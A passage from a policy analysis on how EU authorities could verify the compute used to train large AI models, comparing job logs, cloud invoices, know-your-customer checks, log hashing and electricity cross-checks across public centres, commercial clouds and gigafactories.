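The invoice is less useful if the customer reserves servers for a long period and runs its own scheduler on them. A customer that reserves 4,096 H100s for a year pays for 35.9 million accelerator-hours, enough for 1.3×10^26 FLOP at peak performance. The invoice would be the same whether the customer trained several models near the threshold or trained none and spent the year running a finished model for its users. The customer would have the job log, so the cloud company would have to infer the type of work from measurements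 such as network traffic or power use.

The US government came closest to requiring cloud companies to report training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, would have made them verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. It set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the scheme to domestic customers, because a model trained by a US company could be just as dangerous. The Commerce Department published draft rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the planned reports on foreign customers never began.

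More recent proposals come from the debate over US controls on chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review methods that the US could introduce within about a year. Several could also be useful for checking compute:

| Method | What it involves | Effectiveness | How established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Searching company records for hidden owners before a sale | Medium | Established |
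| Audits of those checks | An outside auditor confirms that the seller carried them out | Medium | Relatively established |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Comparing the declared use with what the customer normally does | Low | Relatively established |
| Compute provisioning audits | Auditing the capacity that a cloud company supplied to its customers | Medium | New |

For the AI Act, know-your-customer checks would help most with adding up a developer's usage across subsidiaries. If a developer rented 3 million hours through each of three subsidiaries, a cloud company that checked who owned them could report one total of 9 million. But a check before the sale gives no evidence of later use, so a regulator would also need the provisioning audit, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as more intrusive.

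They also worry about who would do the checking, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. They therefore favour methods in which private companies and outside auditors do most of it, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. The AI Office, whose safety unit has a few dozen people, also has limited capacity for checking.

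The case for reporting by public centres extends these proposals. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms, and their main examples are large technology companies. Avellar and Grunewald write about chips under US export controls. Neither work is evidence that a European centre or authority has adopted such reporting. The AI Act and EuroHPC's general access terms do not require it.

### Comparing the records

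The table compares three places where a developer might train a model. The last column matters because several large AI companies own their data centres.

| | Public centre | Commercial cloud | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI Office can get the records today | From the provider, or if the centre volunteers them | From the provider, or if the cloud company volunteers them | From the provider, under Article 91 |
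| Independence from the developer | Usually a separate body, though its staff may help with training | A separate company, sometimes a close business partner | None |
| Who can alter the job log | The centre's administrators | The customer, if it runs its own scheduler | The developer |
| Detail | Every job, plus the project's application | Servers and hours, and sometimes jobs | Everything |
| How regular reporting could start | Access terms, for hours that EuroHPC grants | New law or voluntary agreement | New law or voluntary agreement |

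The AI Office has the clearest legal access to records when a company trains a model on its own machines, because the company holds all the evidence and must supply what the Office formally requests. But these records are also the least independent, because the same company writes the estimate and keeps the log used to check it.

Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either own large data centres or have close ties to companies that do, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. A cloud company with a stake in a developer's success has less reason to volunteer awkward figures. Heim and colleagues say their proposed rules should also apply when a company supplies computing power to itself, so that it cannot avoid them by claiming it has no customer.

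#### Can anyone rewrite the log?

The Slurm scheduler keeps its records in an ordinary database, which a public centre's administrators can edit but its users cannot. Administrators normally have innocent reasons for making changes. For example, CINECA reset the budget use of a week's jobs to zero after a fault on Leonardo. Still, a regulator who relies on the records has to trust the administrators or find a way to check them.

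One inexpensive safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code. The centre could calculate the hash of each day's job records and send only the code to EuroHPC or the AI Office. The code reveals nothing about the jobs. If the AI Office obtained the records two years later, it could recalculate the hash and check whether the records had changed. This would expose later edits, but not false entries made before the centre calculated the code.

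An auditor can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with the machine's capacity. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100-class chips, which gives it 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year. The log assigns 70 million hours to projects, and the centre documents 4 million hours of maintenance and 3 million of idle time. That leaves 10.6 million hours without an explanation:

10.6 million × 3.56×10^18 × 0.32 ≈ 1.2×10^25 FLOP

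The gap is large enough to hide a run above the threshold. The electricity bill would help show whether the chips were working during those hours. At 560 watts per chip, the figure from Apertus, working chips would have used about 5.9 gigawatt-hours, far more than idle ones. An auditor could do the same calculation for a commercial cloud if the company disclosed its total number of chips.

Physical inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment they had already shipped. If people will go this far to deceive inspectors in person, a regulator should not treat a database export as proof by itself. Several sources that different people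 control, such as a job log, an award record and an electricity bill, are much harder to falsify consistently.

The records are also useful only if they still exist when the Commission needs them. Under its procedural rules, the Commission has five years after the conduct to fine a provider, or five years after the conduct stops if it is continuing. A failure to notify might count as continuing until the provider notifies. Each formal request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time in court. A centre that deletes its job records after two years could therefore destroy the only outside evidence while the Commission can still impose a fine.

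### Is the difference only legal?

A sceptic could argue that public centres have no advantage over private clouds, because cloud providers also identify their customers, count chip-hours and send bills. The AI Office has no power to demand records from either. If the problem is a lack of legal power, the EU could change the law for every compute provider and gain access to records covering far more computing.

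Private cloud reporting could give the AI Office most of the check that public records would. Usage hours mean the same thing on both kinds of machine, and a cloud that runs its customers' scheduler can have a log as detailed as a public centre's. The advantage of public centres is that they collect applications before a run, whereas a cloud customer normally has to show only that it can pay. A law could require cloud customers to describe their plans too, but somebody would have to read and check the descriptions, and EuroHPC already has reviewers who do this for its applications.

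Reporting by public centres could also start sooner. A new EU law could take years, and cloud companies would probably lobby against it, whereas EuroHPC could change its access terms for the next call. Public reporting would therefore be a sensible and inexpensive trial. The AI Office would learn how many alerts to expect and how often they were false before lawmakers decided whether to impose similar duties on clouds.

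If public centres report during a trial and commercial clouds do not, a team that wants to avoid attention can rent commercial machines instead. Heim and colleagues warn of the same problem between countries, where strict rules in one could drive developers to another. Few teams would leave public centres for this reason, because public hours are free or cheap and a commercial run of this size costs millions, but those that did would be the ones with most to hide.

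### Can a centre check its own flagship model?

Centres want famous models to be trained on their machines because a successful model helps them justify their budgets and attract talented staff. Nobody at a centre wants to report such a project to a regulator. The centre staff who co-wrote papers on Apertus, BLOOM and Lucie were also part of the research teams.

Public ownership alone does not make a usage record independent, and Apertus is the clearest case. CSCS, which keeps the log for Alps, is a unit of ETH Zurich, one of the two universities that developed the model. If regulators had asked CSCS for an independent count, the figure would have come from within one of the developers. This does not cast doubt on the published figures.

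Other users of a public machine provide some protection, because research groups queue for the same limited hours. They would certainly notice a run at the threshold on the H100 part of Jean Zay, where it would take most of a year's supply, but they might not notice it on a machine ten times larger, where it would take only about 8%.

A better protection is to have someone other than the host do the counting. EuroHPC could read the logs of the machines it owns whenever the host, or an institution it belongs to, is among a model's developers. For national machines, a centre in another country could check the count. The reviewers would need a few hours with the job log and the chip counters, but would not need access to the model.

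### How many large runs would public records cover?

Public records would have covered very few notifiable training runs so far. Even Apertus, the closest public run, probably stayed below the threshold. The companies with the largest models mostly train them on their own or their partners' machines. Every company on Heim and colleagues' list of the biggest data-centre operators is American or Chinese. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third in AI, behind the US and China, and deeply reliant on American technology companies.

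If a model offered in the EU was trained without using European public centres, the AI Office can question its provider, or the provider's representative in the EU, but it cannot check the answers against the records of those centres. Reporting by public centres would therefore provide no check on most of the models that worry regulators most.

The records would matter more for smaller European developers. A start-up training its first large model at an AI factory, or a team modifying an openly released model, is likely to have less legal support than OpenAI or Google and may not realise that it must notify. The centre may hold the only record of the training run outside the developer's control.

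Public runs could also help the AI Office judge private ones. If centres measured and published the achieved speed of large training runs, the AI Office would have reference values for typical designs and chips. A provider that declared 20% utilisation on H100s, when similar public runs achieved 35%, would have to explain the difference. At present the AI Office would have to compare the provider's figure with estimates from the industry or from papers. Private engineers may get better results than public ones, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask a question rather than evidence of a violation.

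### Who keeps the log at a gigafactory?

Gigafactories could considerably increase the coverage of public records. A site with 25,000 H100-equivalents has about 219 million accelerator-hours a year. A training run at the threshold with Apertus's utilisation would take 8.9 million, so the site could train about 24 such models a year if it did nothing else. But public bodies will buy only part of the computing time, so these sites will not be public centres in the way LUMI is.

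A developer could win 2.7 million hours from the share that public bodies have bought and pay the consortium for another 6.2 million. The total of 8.9 million hours would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. EuroHPC's award record would show only about 30% of them, and the rest would be an ordinary commercial sale, although all the hours would be on the same chips in the same building, perhaps even under the same scheduler.

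If the consortium runs one scheduler for the whole site, a complete log will exist, and the only difficulty is who may add up its public and commercial parts. The contracts could require the consortium to count each customer's hours across the site and to apply the same reporting level to commercial customers as to public projects. Consortia might resist, because commercial customers could move to a competitor without such a rule. Public bodies have the most influence before they sign, while the consortia still want them as customers.

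The consortium's members may be AI developers or cloud companies. If one of them trained its own model at the site, it would be the provider, and the AI Office could ask it for the log under Article 91. The log would then come from a company with a financial interest in what it shows, much as it would from a private data centre. To avoid this, the contracts would have to give an outside auditor the right to read the log and compare it with the site's total capacity and electricity use.
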